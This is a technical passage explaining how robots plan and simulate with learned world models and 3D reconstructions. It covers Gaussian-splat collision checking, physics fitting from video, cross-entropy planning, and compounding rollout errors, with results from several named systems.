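The planner starts with a rough path, such as a straight line, and uses gradient descent to move the waypoints so that this sum plus a penalty for control effort decreases. To test it, Adamkiewicz and colleagues rendered images of 3D models of a playground, a church and Stonehenge, fitted NeRFs to the images, and checked the planned paths against the original models, so errors in a NeRF could show up as collisions. In the playground, the predicted collision penalty and the true overlap with the original model fell together, and the final path touched nothing. All the flights were simulated, and planning was slow, taking about 20 seconds for a first path and 2 seconds for each update.

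Whether an object blocks light does not always show whether it will block a robot. A drone can't fly through a clean window, for example, but a sturdy robot can push through tall grass that hides what is behind it. *Splatblox* (2025) describes an outdoor system that builds a splat from camera and laser data as the robot moves, with a map that accounts for which ground the robot can cross.

### Planning a flight through a splat

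Collision checks are faster in a splat because each blob has a definite position and shape. In *Splat-Nav*, Chen, Shorinwa and colleagues (2024) treat every blob as a solid ellipsoid that extends one standard deviation from its centre. They chose this cut-off because a rendering of the ellipsoids closely matched the splat's own depth images. A larger cut-off would give the robot more margin.

Let d be the vector between the centres of the robot and a blob, and let A and B be matrices that describe their shapes (for a sphere of radius r, r² times the identity matrix). The two don't overlap if and only if some number u between 0 and 1 gives

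K(u) = dᵀ [A/(1 − u) + B/u]⁻¹ d > 1.

For two spheres, the largest value of K is D²/(r₁ + r₂)², where D is the distance between the centres, so the condition is that D exceeds the sum of the radii. A drone with a radius of 25 cm and a blob with a radius of 5 cm pass the test when their centres are 40 cm apart (K = 1.78) and fail it at 28 cm (K = 0.87). The program finds the u that maximizes K by repeatedly halving the range. If it stops early, it underestimates K, so it may report a collision that wouldn't happen but can't miss a real overlap.

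Splat-Nav then plans a path in three steps:

1. It marks the cells of a 3D grid that contain parts of blobs and finds the shortest route through the free cells.
2. It builds a corridor around the route from convex regions, whose flat walls separate the robot from the nearby blobs.
3. It fits a smooth Bézier curve inside the corridor. Such a curve never leaves the region spanned by its control points, so keeping those points inside the walls keeps the whole curve inside.

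In simulation, Chen and colleagues planned 100 routes through each of eight splats, one dense and one sparse for each of four places. Their planner always found a path, and no path touched an ellipsoid. Four planners that represented the scene as points instead of ellipsoids sometimes hit something or found no path. But three of the places were real and had no accurate mesh, so the team measured clearance from the splat itself. The result supports the planner's geometry but doesn't show that the splats matched the places.

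Real flights are a better test of the map. A drone flew 120 times through an indoor maze towards one of four objects, and it collided once. On that flight, it estimated its position by comparing camera images with the splat, and it flew past its goal. The camera faced the edge of the scene, where there were few training photographs and the splat was poor. On other flights, the drone came closer to the blobs than the plan allowed but didn't touch anything real, partly because the planner assumed a radius of 25 cm when the drone's was about 18 cm.

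Chen and colleagues write that "our ultimate safety rests on the completeness of the map". If nobody photographed a cable, the splat has a hole there and the planner treats it as free space. If someone moves a chair after the scan, the planner avoids its old position and may fly through its new one. A floater blocks a route that is really open. Splat-Nav works only with static scenes reconstructed beforehand, though *SAFER-Splat* (2024) addresses maps that the robot builds as it goes.

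### From a scan to an interactive simulation

To predict what happens after contact, a simulation needs separate objects that can move. In *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions*, Zhang, Sha and colleagues (2025) simulated three robot-arm tasks: packing a plush sloth into a small box, threading a rope through a clip, and pushing a T-shaped block to a target. They built these simulations partly from scans and partly from other sources.

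| Step | Measured | Estimated or assumed | Supplied by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scan the workspace and each object | Phone video | Camera poses and splats | Choice of objects to scan |
| Separate the robot, objects and background | | | Cuts made by hand in a splat editor |
| Add surfaces and joints | | Exact alignment of the scan with the 3D models | 3D models of the robot, box and clip; rough alignment |
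| Assign physical properties | Video of a person handling the rope and the sloth | Stiffness, damping and collision constants that fit the video | The block's stiffness; the decision that the box and clip can't move |
| Run the physics engine | | Simplified contact and friction | The force at which the gripper stops closing |
| Move the blobs and render them | Images from the robot's cameras, to correct the colours | Motion of each blob, from the body it belongs to | |

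The simulation stores each object twice: a mesh or a set of points determines what touches what, and the splat provides the picture. Physical properties usually need more information than the scan contains. Suppose a robot gives the mug a quick push with impulse J, meaning force multiplied by time. If the mug slides without tipping, it travels

J² / (2 μ g m²),

where m is its mass, μ its coefficient of friction with the table and g the acceleration due to gravity. If the engineer's guess for the friction is half the true value, the simulated mug slides twice as far as the real one. If the guess for the mass is half the true value, it slides four times as far. An engineer can weigh the mug and measure the friction by tilting the table, but someone has to do this for every object that matters.

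Joints need similar attention. Zhang and colleagues' robot came with a model that describes its links and joints, and the program assigned each blob in the scanned robot to the nearest link. A scanned cupboard has no such model, so a person or another program has to decide where the hinge is, even though a closed door may look like part of the wall.

The physics engine divides each time step into smaller steps. In each one, it computes the forces inside the soft objects, then their collisions with themselves, the robot, the fixed meshes and the ground. Zhang and colleagues used only friction to hold objects in the gripper, so the rope can slip out. Some simulators instead attach an object to the gripper as soon as the gripper closes.

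The program then updates the splat. A blob on a rigid body rotates and moves with it, and a blob on the sloth moves by a weighted average of the movements of nearby points. The whole process runs at 5 to 30 frames per second on one graphics processor. Shadows are fixed in the scanned colours, so the pictures can be wrong even when the motion is right.

Developers are automating parts of this work. NVIDIA's *SimFoundry*, for example, generates simulation scenes. Developers can also save work by using the reconstruction only as a background. In a workflow that World Labs developed with the simulation company Lightwheel, Marble turns a 360-degree image into a splat, and engineers add ready-made objects, robots, tasks and scoring rules in NVIDIA's Isaac Sim. A ready-made mug may have realistic physics but still behave differently from the mug on the real table.

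### PhysTwin: fitting the physics of one object

The physical constants for the rope and the sloth came from PhysTwin, which fits an object's dynamics to video much as a NeRF fits a scene's appearance to photographs. For *PhysTwin*, Jiang, Hsu and colleagues (2025) filmed people lifting, stretching, pushing and squeezing ropes, stuffed animals, cloth and packages. Each recording lasted 1 to 10 seconds and used three cameras that also measure depth.

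In PhysTwin's model of masses and springs, the force on mass i is

Fᵢ = Σⱼ [kᵢⱼ (‖xⱼ − xᵢ‖ − lᵢⱼ) eᵢⱼ − γ (vᵢ − vⱼ)] + Fᵢ,ext.

Here x and v are positions and velocities, kᵢⱼ is the stiffness of the spring between masses i and j, lᵢⱼ its length at rest, and eᵢⱼ the direction from i to j. The constant γ damps the motion, and the last term covers gravity, collisions and the hands. At each time step Δt, the program updates

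vᵢ ← δ (vᵢ + Δt Fᵢ/mᵢ), then xᵢ ← xᵢ + Δt vᵢ,

where δ is a drag factor. These updates are a transition in the sense of the first section, with the positions of the hands as the action.

Fitting the constants takes several stages. The cameras see only part of the toy, so a generative model first produces a complete 3D shape from one image, filling in the hidden side from what it learned on other objects. A trial-and-error search then sets the maximum distance between masses joined by a spring, the maximum number of springs per mass, and a single stiffness for the whole toy. Finally, gradient descent fits a separate stiffness for each of the tens of thousands of springs. The loss compares the simulated toy with the measured depth and with points tracked through the video, so the stiffness comes from this toy's own movements.

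The video can't determine how heavy or stiff the toy is. If every mass, stiffness and damping constant in these equations doubles, the accelerations stay the same, so the toy moves identically when the hands follow the same path. A heavy, stiff toy and a light, soft one can therefore fit the recording equally well, but if they fell against a mug, the heavy one would push it harder.

Jiang and colleagues fitted each model to the first 70% of a recording and compared its predictions with the rest. They also tested whether a model fitted to one interaction could predict another. For example, they fitted a model to a person lifting a toy sloth with one hand, then used it to predict what happened when someone stretched the legs with both hands. They tested 11 pairs of interactions, each in both directions. They ran the comparison method, GS-Dynamics, on the same recordings. It trains a neural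 network to predict the motion.

| | PhysTwin: tracking error | PhysTwin: outline overlap | GS-Dynamics: tracking error | GS-Dynamics: outline overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the video used for fitting | 0.009 | 84.4% | 0.022 | 72.1% |
| Rest of the same video | 0.022 | 72.5% | 0.070 | 49.8% |
| A different interaction | 0.018 | 72.2% | 0.038 | 63.4% |

PhysTwin predicted new interactions about as well as it predicted the rest of the original recording. This is good evidence that it had learned something about the object rather than just memorising one movement, which is all a dynamic splat stores. One recording is very little data for a neural network like GS-Dynamics, but GS-Dynamics didn't improve when the team gave it 30 recordings of one type of motion.

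Which masses the springs connect seems to matter more than how stiff each spring is. With one stiffness shared by all springs, the tracking error on the rest of the video was 0.025, slightly worse than the full method's 0.022. Without the search for which masses to connect, the error was 0.034.

All these tests used the same physical object the team had filmed, and PhysTwin received the actual path of the hands. Another toy sloth, even a similar one, would need its own video.

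### Predicting friction from a picture

A robot walking outdoors can't physically test every patch of ground before stepping on it. *From Pixels to Executable Physics* (Chen, Pang and colleagues, 2026) describes DR-WM, which estimates the ground's physical properties from a single image. The aim is to predict when a command that produces steady walking on one surface will cause slipping on another. Several team members work for DEEP Robotics, which makes the four-legged robots used in the study.

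A feed-forward network reconstructs the geometry, and a second network gives every pixel scores between 0 and 1 for friction, roughness and stiffness. To label the 2.58 million training images, the team used a segmentation model to sort the pixels into 32 classes, such as types of terrain, and looked up each class in a table of properties produced by a language model. Nobody measured the properties in the images. The second network scores well against held-out labels from the same table, but this shows only that it reproduces the table, which could be wrong about a particular patch of snow.

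Chen and colleagues used calibration to link the scores to real physics. They replayed recorded robot commands in a physics simulator and adjusted the contact constants until the simulated robot moved like the real one. This fixed one point on the scale that converts scores into constants, and they assumed values for the ends to determine the rest. They call the approach "behavior-grounded" because it fits the robot's behaviour, and they acknowledge that the constants may not be the ground's true material properties. Several combinations of friction and stiffness might produce the same walk.

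They tested the calibrated system on 34 clips from 22 held-out scenes. The three versions below used the same geometry and commands and differed only in their contact properties.

| Contact properties | Error in the robot's path | Error in roll and pitch |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator's defaults | 16.8 cm | 8.0° |
| One average for the whole scene | 14.5 cm | 4.8° |
| Separate values for each place | 13.8 cm | 3.4° |

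Most of the improvement came from better average values. Knowing which patch was slippery noticeably improved predictions of the robot's tilt but hardly changed its predicted path.

DR-WM also generates video. The simulator computes the robot's motion, which determines the path of its camera, and a video model generates what the camera would see. The system uses these frames to extend the map, so the simulated robot can walk beyond the area in the first image. But the new ground and its friction are partly invented. In a separate test on 50 scenes, the average path error after 9.6 seconds was 1.24 metres when the system extended its map and 1.35 metres when it kept its initial map.

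The physics made more difference when the predictions guided a choice. In 90 difficult scenes, an 8-billion-parameter vision-language model chose between routes. Without predictions, its choices led to an average foot slip of 0.158 metres per second. Videos from Wan, an ordinary video generator, helped it get closer to its goals but raised the slip to 0.177. DR-WM's predictions helped it get closer still and reduced the slip to 0.132. This is consistent with the team's concern that video models can make a slippery route look safe.

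### World Labs' simulations for training robots

World Labs' *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026) describes a commercial system the company calls real-to-sim-to-real. The technology comes from SceniX, a robotics simulation company that joined World Labs in July 2026 and where several members of Zhang's team had worked. The company says engineers capture a robot, its sensors, the objects around it and demonstrations of a task, and reconstruct them as an interactive simulation. The software then produces thousands of versions with different lighting, clutter, camera positions and physics.

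World Labs says policies trained entirely in these simulations have worked on several kinds of real robot, in some cases for hours. It also shows videos of a two-armed robot packing a box in simulation and in reality, where the same sequence of commands produces closely matching results. These are the company's own claims about technology it calls proprietary. The videos show that the simulation can be accurate, but not how often it is.

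World Labs acknowledges that an object's shape, weight and friction may be uncertain, and that simple models can't fully capture how cables, packaging and tools deform. One way to handle this uncertainty is to vary the physics during training. If a mug might weigh anything from 300 to 700 grams, a policy can be trained on the whole range and learn a grip that works throughout. This is useful for training, but it doesn't predict how far this particular mug will slide.

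### Liquids, hidden contents and people who don't react

PhysTwin's model doesn't suit coffee, because its springs join each point to the same neighbours throughout, while the parts of a liquid keep changing neighbours. An engineer would need a different kind of simulation for the coffee and a way to connect it to the mug.

Soft solids are difficult to simulate too. Zhang and colleagues tried to build their tasks in IsaacLab, a general-purpose robot simulator, but could not get it to simulate a stable grasp of the plush toy, and they had to approximate the rope as a chain of rigid links. Their own simulator handled both, but when they replayed the real robot's commands in it, the toy ended up in the box somewhat more often than in reality. They think simplified contact or friction is the likely cause. Small errors matter in contact because a finger that is a millimetre off may miss the edge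 of an object completely. Cloth makes this worse, since every fold brings new parts of the fabric into contact.

Hidden contents, such as coffee in an opaque mug, can be detected only from how the object moves. PhysTwin and DR-WM both set their constants from recorded motion, but these can go out of date. If someone fills the mug after the recording, it looks the same from the side, and the simulation will still treat it as empty.

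People, including drivers, raise a different problem because they choose their own actions. Suppose engineers reconstruct a street from one recorded drive, including the car behind the recording car. If the recording car brakes harder in the simulation than it did in the real drive, the car behind still follows its recorded path and may drive through it. Engineers can give the car behind a driving policy, but they must learn or write it from other evidence because the recording shows only how its driver responded to the original braking.

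## Planning with a learned world model

A world model can predict the result of a push, but an agent still needs a way to choose which push to make. It can search for a good action each time it has to act, train a policy beforehand on experience the model generates, or run one network that produces the expected future and the actions together.

### Searching at decision time

In model-predictive control, an agent plans several steps ahead, carries out only the first action, observes the result and plans again. To plan, it needs a world model, a cost that scores each predicted end state, and a way to find action sequences with a low cost. Many planners use the cross-entropy method for this search:

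1. Choose a bell curve for each number in the action sequence, such as how far the gripper moves sideways at step 1.
2. Draw N action sequences from these curves.
3. Roll out each sequence in the world model and compute the cost of its predicted end state.
4. Keep the k sequences with the lowest costs.
5. Set the mean and spread of each curve to the mean and spread of the k kept sequences.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 a fixed number of times, then return the means.

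The method needs only predictions from the model, so it works equally well with a neural network or a physics engine.

Suppose a robot has to slide the mug 20 centimetres to a mark, and the table ends 10 centimetres beyond the mark. The robot chooses only the speed v at which the mug leaves the gripper. The model has correctly learned that the mug slides a distance of v²/(2μg) when the coefficient of friction μ is 0.3. The cost is the mug's distance from the mark in centimetres, plus 100 if the mug goes over the edge.

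| Speed of push | Predicted slide | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 m/s | 6.1 cm | 13.9 |
| 0.8 m/s | 10.9 cm | 9.1 |
| 1.0 m/s | 17.0 cm | 3.0 |
| 1.2 m/s | 24.5 cm | 4.5 |
| 1.4 m/s | 33.3 cm | 113.3 |

With k = 2, the planner keeps 1.0 and 1.2, so the next curve has a mean of 1.1 and a spread of 0.1. Suppose it then draws 1.02, 1.07, 1.12 and 1.19. The model predicts slides of 17.7, 19.5, 21.3 and 24.1 centimetres, and the planner keeps 1.07 and 1.12. If it stops there, the robot pushes at their mean, 1.095 m/s, and the model predicts a slide of 20.4 centimetres.

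Replanning lets the robot recover from some model errors. If the real table is rougher and the mug slides only 70% as far as predicted, the first push leaves it about 6 centimetres short. The robot sees the gap, plans a slide of 6 centimetres and ends up about 2 centimetres short, and a third push leaves about half a centimetre. But if the mug slides 1.6 times as far as predicted, the first push sends it off the table, and the robot can't recover by replanning.

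### V-JEPA 2: search over compressed codes

In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of search on real robot arms. They first trained an encoder of up to a billion parameters on more than a million hours of internet video and a million images. In this stage, the model predicted the codes of hidden parts of each video, without any information about actions.

They then froze the encoder and trained a 300-million-parameter predictor on less than 62 hours of video from Droid, a public collection of recordings of people operating a Franka robot arm. Each action is seven numbers giving the change in the hand's position, orientation and gripper opening over a quarter of a second. The clips had no labels for task or success and included failures, which many robot datasets lack.

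The user sets a goal by supplying a photograph of the desired result. For a sequence of actions a₁, …, a_T, the cost is

‖P(a₁, …, a_T; s, z) − z_goal‖₁,

where P is the predictor, s the current pose of the robot's hand, z the code of the current image and z_goal the code of the photograph. The planner minimises this cost with the cross-entropy method and never draws a picture.

The team ran the system on Franka arms in two laboratories that don't appear in Droid, with one uncalibrated camera and no further training. For comparison, they fine-tuned Octo on all of Droid. Octo is a policy that maps images directly to actions, and its developers had pretrained it on over a million robot recordings. The table averages results from the two laboratories, with ten trials per task in each.

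| Task | V-JEPA 2 | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding the cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding the box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up and place the cup | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up and place the box | 65% | 10% |

This is good evidence that a model can learn useful predictions mostly from video without actions and then apply them in a new place. But for picking and placing, the researchers gave the planner three goal photographs, showing the object in the gripper, then near its destination, then in place. The planner used these goals for 4, 10 and 4 steps respectively. Without the intermediate photographs, it would have to look much further ahead, because moving an empty hand towards the cup does little to make the scene resemble the final picture. Assran and colleagues explain that prediction errors build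 up over longer rollouts and that the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially with their length.

The predictor also has to infer the arm's "forward" direction from the image, and the team tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked well. In one reaching test, the cost was lowest for a movement of about 5 centimetres, although the correct movement was 10. With an error like that, the robot needs extra steps but can still reach its target.

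Assran and colleagues ran the same search with Cosmos, a 7-billion-parameter video generator from an earlier generation than Cosmos 3. They fine-tuned this model on Droid too. Both planners looked one step ahead and used one RTX 4090 graphics card. These results are from the second laboratory.

| | V-JEPA 2 | Cosmos |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions per action | 8,000 | 800 |
| Planning time per action | 16 seconds | 4 minutes |
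| Reach | 100% | 80% |
| Grasp the cup / the box | 60% / 20% | 0% / 20% |
| Pick and place the cup / the box | 80% / 50% | 0% / 0% |

A prediction took about 2 milliseconds with V-JEPA 2 and 300 with Cosmos. Picking and placing an object takes 18 actions, so planning alone would take about five minutes with V-JEPA 2 and more than an hour with Cosmos. The success rates are weaker evidence for predicting codes instead of pixels, because the Cosmos planner tried a tenth as many candidates and the two models also differ in training data and size. The Cosmos planner also compared latents with the goal, so the slow part was removing noise from the latents, not drawing the frames.

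### Learning inside the model

Search starts again from nothing at every step. The alternative is to do the work in advance and train a policy inside the world model:

1. Take a starting point from recorded data.
2. Let the policy choose an action, let the world model predict the next latent, and repeat to produce an imagined rollout.
3. Score each imagined step with a learned reward model, and use a value network to estimate the rewards that would follow after the rollout ends.
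4. Change the policy to make actions more likely if they led to more reward than the value network expected, and less likely if they led to less.

In its simplest form, the comparison in step 4 is

Aₜ = rₜ + γ rₜ₊₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹ rₜ₊ₙ₋₁ + γⁿ vₜ₊ₙ − vₜ,

where r is the predicted reward, v the value network's estimate, n the length of the rollout and γ a number slightly below 1 that discounts later rewards. A policy trained this way on imagined pushes would choose about 1.1 m/s immediately, without comparing candidates. The world model is no longer needed when the policy acts.

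*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) uses this method to train an agent, Dreamer 4, to collect diamonds in Minecraft. Finding one takes an experienced player about 20 minutes, or about 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions. An earlier version of the agent, described in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), learned to find diamonds by playing the game for up to 100 million steps. Dreamer 4 learned from 2,541 hours of recorded human play, without playing the game during training. This is closer to robotics, where a half-trained policy can damage things.

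Hafner and colleagues first trained a world model with 2 billion parameters on the recordings. Next they trained the policy to imitate the players and a reward model to recognise events such as obtaining an item. Then they improved the policy on imagined rollouts, keeping the world model fixed.

Two design choices address problems from the section on actions. To avoid optimistic predictions, the world model was trained on a representative sample of the recordings, and the extra successful ones were used only for the policy and rewards. The world model also could not see which task the agent was pursuing. Otherwise it could have learned that a player who wants iron tends to find it, whatever the player does.

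Dreamer 4 was the first agent to obtain diamonds after learning from recordings alone, though it did so in only 0.7% of 1,000 one-hour episodes. It made an iron pickaxe, a step towards getting diamonds, in 29% of episodes. A policy built on Gemma 3, a general vision-language model, and trained to imitate the same recordings made one in 11%. An older agent from OpenAI, trained on 270,000 hours of YouTube videos, rarely got beyond making sticks.

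Some of Dreamer 4's advantage came before any imagined practice. A policy trained only to imitate the players did better when it started from the world model's internal features than from Gemma 3's. Imagined practice then improved performance further, with the largest gains on the hardest items.

The researchers gave Dreamer 4 a fixed list of intermediate tasks to complete in order, so the agent didn't plan the whole route to a diamond. With a discount factor of γ = 0.997 and 20 steps per second, a reward loses half its value for every 11.5 seconds of delay, so a diamond 20 minutes away has almost no value.

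The world model is accurate over short periods, but it retains only 9.6 seconds of context. A person who tried 16 tasks inside it, such as digging a pit or building a wall, completed 14, compared with 5 in the best competing model. The model also needs few recordings with known actions. Training with actions for 100 of the 2,541 hours of video gave 85% of the PSNR improvement that came from having actions for all of them. A robot developer with plenty of video but few logged commands might therefore be able to use the same approach.

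Training in imagination has also worked on a real robot, and the quality of the world model made a large difference. *A Case of Mistaken Identity* (2026) describes how to repair a world model using simulated examples of counterfactual actions. The team trained one policy in the original model and another in the repaired model, then gave each 50 real trials in each of four scenes. Both policies faced the same object placements in random order, and the operator didn't know which was running. The policy trained in the repaired model succeeded in 76.5% of trials overall, compared with 46.0% for the other policy. In a two-step task with a cup and a banana, the rates were 62% and 14%.

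### Generating the future and the actions together

Hou and colleagues describe policies and world models as different queries to one joint distribution, p(x′, a | o, l), over the future x′ and the actions a, given an observation o and an instruction l. Leaving out the future gives a policy, and fixing the actions gives a world model. Fixing the future gives an inverse dynamics model, which infers the actions that lead from one image to another.

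A world action model learns the joint distribution, which can also be written as

p(x′, a | o, l) = p(x′ | o, l) p(a | o, x′).

For the instruction "slide the mug to the mark", the first factor produces a video of the mug arriving at the mark, and the second finds the hand movements that go with it. Some systems use separate networks for the two factors, and others generate video and actions in one process. Either way, the model generates a future that resembles its training demonstrations, along with matching actions. The video shows an intended result rather than the effect of an arbitrary action, so the model doesn't compare a gentle push with a hard one.

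Ye, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies*, present DreamZero, an NVIDIA model with 14 billion parameters that started as the video generator Wan2.1. It works in a loop:

1. Encode the recent camera images, the robot's joint positions and the instruction.
2. Start from random noise for the next stretch of video and the next 48 actions, and remove the noise from both together.
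3. Execute the actions, which take 1.6 seconds, while computing the next set.
4. Replace the predicted frames in the model's memory with the frames that the cameras recorded.

The last step replaces generated frames with real ones, which keeps errors in the generated video from building up. This replacement isn't possible in a game or an imagined rollout because there are no real frames.

Ye and colleagues trained DreamZero on about 500 hours of recordings of people operating a two-armed AgiBot robot in 22 places. They compared it with vision-language-action models (VLAs), which are policies that start from a model of images and text and output actions without predicting the future. The best VLA had already trained on thousands of hours of robot data before it trained on the same 500 hours. In new places with new objects, DreamZero completed 62.2% of the average task, and the best VLA completed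 27.4%. On ten kinds of task absent from the 500 hours, such as ironing and untying shoelaces, the figures were 39.5% and 16.3%.

These scores give credit for partly completed tasks. On new tasks with a second robot, a single Franka arm, DreamZero fully succeeded in 9 of 40 attempts (22.5%), while two leading VLAs, GR00T N1.6 and π0.5, succeeded in 5 of 40 (12.5%) and 3 of 40 (7.5%). In most of DreamZero's failures, the generated video showed the wrong movement, and the robot then carried it out.

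DreamZero initially took 5.7 seconds to produce 1.6 seconds of movement. Ye and colleagues reduced this to 0.15 seconds on NVIDIA's GB200 hardware by splitting the work between processors, reusing intermediate results, lowering numerical precision and removing the noise in one step instead of 16.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Native Video-Action Pretraining for Generalizable Robot Control*, trained LingBot-VA 2.0 from scratch for robot control instead of adapting a video generator. While the robot executes one set of actions, the model predicts their outcome and uses that prediction to prepare the next set. When the real images arrive, they overwrite the prediction. For this purpose, the team trained the model to predict what follows from a given action, so it also contains a world model in the narrower sense. The robot can execute up to 225 actions per second. After training on 20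 demonstrations of each of four real tasks, LingBot-VA 2.0 outperformed both π0.5 and its predecessor, LingBot-VA.

A newer system, *M-WAM* (2026), averaged 46.7% success on three real tasks with a robot arm, twice the 23.3% of LingBot-VA, the best of the models compared with it. Models of this kind score much higher in simulation. On RoboTwin, a simulated benchmark for two-armed robots, Zhang and colleagues report 92.2% for LingBot-VA and 93.6% for its successor. The real tasks were different from the simulated ones, so the move to a physical robot doesn't explain the whole gap, but a score above 90% on RoboTwin doesn't mean that a model is reliable on a physical robot.

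### When predicting pixels helps and when it only costs time

Predicting video seems to help most during training. NVIDIA's *Pretrained to Imagine, Fine-Tuned to Act*, a review of world action models, notes that two such models, DreamZero and Fast-WAM, performed best when they learned to predict video while learning to act. Video gives the network far more to learn from than a short list of motor commands. A network that has learned how cups tip and cloth folds needs fewer robot demonstrations.

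The robot may not have to generate video when it acts. Fast-WAM learns from video prediction but doesn't generate video when choosing actions, and in simulation it performs nearly as well as LingBot-VA. According to measurements cited in NVIDIA's review, models that generate the video take 590 to 800 milliseconds for each set of actions, while π0.5 takes about 190. The reviewer is not convinced by simulation results alone, and a harder test gives some reason for caution. *M-WAM* reports a lead over Fast-WAM of only 1.3 percentage points on RoboTwin but 33.1 points on LIBERO-Plus, which varies the lighting, background, layout and robot. The two models also differ in other ways, so skipping the video may not be the cause of the larger gap.

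Even a model that generates video may not need to finish the video before choosing actions. For the fastest version of DreamZero, Ye and colleagues trained the network to produce clean actions while the video was still mostly noise. This cut inference time from about 350 to 150 milliseconds with little loss of performance, apparently because the actions depend more on the rough course of the movement than on textures and reflections. Such shortcuts are riskier in tasks that require precision. *1Step-WAM* (2026), which generates actions in a single step, finds that stacking cups and hanging up a mug are more sensitive to action errors because they need exact alignment.

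A generated image can also make an instruction more specific. If there are three coasters on the table, a picture of the mug in place shows which one "put the mug on the coaster" refers to. Physical Intelligence's π0.7 uses a world model to generate pictures of intermediate goals and passes them to a VLA. According to NVIDIA's review, this improved the robot's ability to follow complicated instructions.

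Generating pixels is mostly a waste of time when a planner has to compare many candidates and the cost depends on only a few facts. In the mug search, the planner needs a single number from each rollout, the mug's final position. As long as the compressed code preserves that position accurately, generating the wallpaper 8,000 times doesn't help the planner choose. The section on scoring discusses whether better-looking video leads to better decisions.

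### 3D-Belief: planning over sampled 3D scenes

Planners can also work with predicted 3D scenes. *3D-Belief* (Yin, Wen and colleagues, 2026) addresses how a robot can find an object, such as a red mug, in a home it has never visited. A planner that uses only a reconstruction has no information about the next room. A video model can generate that room, but it may generate a different one when the robot looks again.

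3D-Belief is a diffusion model trained on many scenes that outputs Gaussian splats. It keeps the blobs that come from camera images apart from the blobs it has imagined, and each blob also carries a code that the program can compare with text. The robot searches as follows:

1. Add the newest image to the observed blobs and discard all the imagined ones.
2. Sample several completions of the unseen part of the home.
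3. Render the views along each candidate path in each completion.
4. Score how well the views match the name of the target, then follow the best path and repeat.

The completions are samples from an approximate belief, as defined in the first section. If most of them show a kitchen behind a door, the robot has a reason to look for a mug there. It no longer has that reason once a single real image shows that the room is a bathroom.

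In simulated homes not used in training, 3D-Belief found the target in 59.2% of episodes. Gemini 3.0, a general-purpose model that chose actions directly from the images, found it in 45.0%, and SPOC, a policy trained for this kind of search, found it in 31.7%. Exploring with VGGT's reconstruction alone succeeded in 27.5% of episodes. Two systems that generated video and then converted it to 3D with VGGT succeeded in 26.1% and 25.0%.

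Missing or inconsistent imagination only partly explains the low scores of the VGGT systems. When Gemini 3.0 chose destinations from VGGT's reconstruction, it succeeded in 25.0% of episodes, well below its score without the reconstruction, so the way these systems connect their parts probably also hurt them. A separate test supports the case for explicit geometry more directly. Yin and colleagues moved the imagined camera along a path that returned to its start and compared the final view with the first. The visual difference between the two views, measured by LPIPS, was 0.123 for 3D-Belief and 0.555 for a combination of a video model and VGGT.

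On a real mobile robot in a mock apartment, 3D-Belief succeeded in 55.6% of episodes and Gemini 3.0 in 23.1%. Those percentages would fit 5 successes out of 9 and 3 out of 13, so the number of trials may have been small. In simulation, however, 3D-Belief scored slightly lower than Gemini 3.0, 40.2 against 41.5, on a measure that combines success with time taken.

3D-Belief shows that a learned prior can output a splat and that a planner can benefit from both the prior and the splat. It also records which parts of the scene were observed and which were generated, while Lyra's finished splats do not. But Yin and colleagues assume a static world, so the robot can use the model to decide where to look for the mug but not how to push it.

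### Policies that act without predicting

A VLA needs no rollouts and processes shorter sequences, since it takes in a few images rather than a video. NVIDIA's review estimates that video sequences are often about ten times as long, so training on the same data takes more compute. The review finds no clear winner so far. In April 2026, DreamZero led π0.5 by 1,750 points to 1,622 on RoboArena, a public ranking based on tests with real robots. If the points follow the usual Elo scale, DreamZero would win about two comparisons in three. The reviewer expects the next generation of robot models to combine the two approaches.

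One way to combine a policy with a world model is to have the policy propose actions and the world model check them. *EmbodiedSkills* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) leaves an existing policy unchanged and has it propose five actions. Three separately trained models predict the outcome of each, and the program picks an action using both the predicted scores and how closely the models agree. The models learned from simulations of different actions taken from the same starting state, so their training data shows what each action causes. Success rose only slightly, from 76.3% to 78.6% on one set of simulated tasks, from 33.9% to 36.8% on another, and from 77.1% to 77.9% on a third.

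Selecting among proposed actions can improve on a policy only if at least one proposal is good and the model's predictions identify it. The predictions of a model trained mostly on successes may not. *World Models Dream of Success* (2026) reports that one such model predicted outcomes that looked like success for 65 of 71 action sequences that had failed on a real cup task.

Search lets the user change the goal without retraining, an advantage these success rates don't measure. If someone puts a laptop next to the mark, an engineer can add a penalty for hitting it to the cost function, and the planner will look for a push that avoids it. A policy trained only on demonstrations has no such function to edit and may need new demonstrations with a laptop on the table.

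## How errors arise, grow and can be detected

A robot that uses a static splat of a kitchen gets worse images as it moves away from the photographed viewpoints, but the errors don't grow with time, because each image depends only on the splat and the camera pose. A learned world model makes each prediction from its previous one, so a small error in a mug's position at one step becomes part of the input to the next.

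### How one-step errors add up

Let f be the real transition and f̂ the model's version of it. (For simplicity, both give a single outcome.) Reality follows s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t), while the rollout follows ŝ_{t+1} = f̂(ŝ_t, a_t). The error at step t is the distance e_t = ‖ŝ_t − s_t‖. Comparing both with what the model would have predicted from the true state gives

e_{t+1} ≤ ‖f̂(ŝ_t, a_t) − f̂(s_t, a_t)‖ + ‖f̂(s_t, a_t) − f(s_t, a_t)‖ ≤ L e_t + ε.

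Here ε is the largest error that the model makes in one step from a correct state, and L is the largest factor by which it can stretch the gap between two states in one step. In the worst case, e_{t+1} = L e_t + ε. If the rollout starts from the correct state, the error after T steps is

e_T = ε (1 + L + L² + … + L^{T−1}) = ε (L^T − 1)/(L − 1),

or simply εT when L = 1. The table uses ε = 1 mm.

| L | Example | After 20 steps | After 100 steps |
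|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | A marble settling at the bottom of a bowl | 9 mm | 10 mm |
| 1 | A mug standing on a level table | 20 mm | 100 mm |
| 1.1 | A mug balanced on the edge of its base | 57 mm | 138 m |

When L is below 1, the error never exceeds ε/(1 − L), but when L is above 1, the bound on the error grows exponentially, and by the last entry it is too large to be useful.

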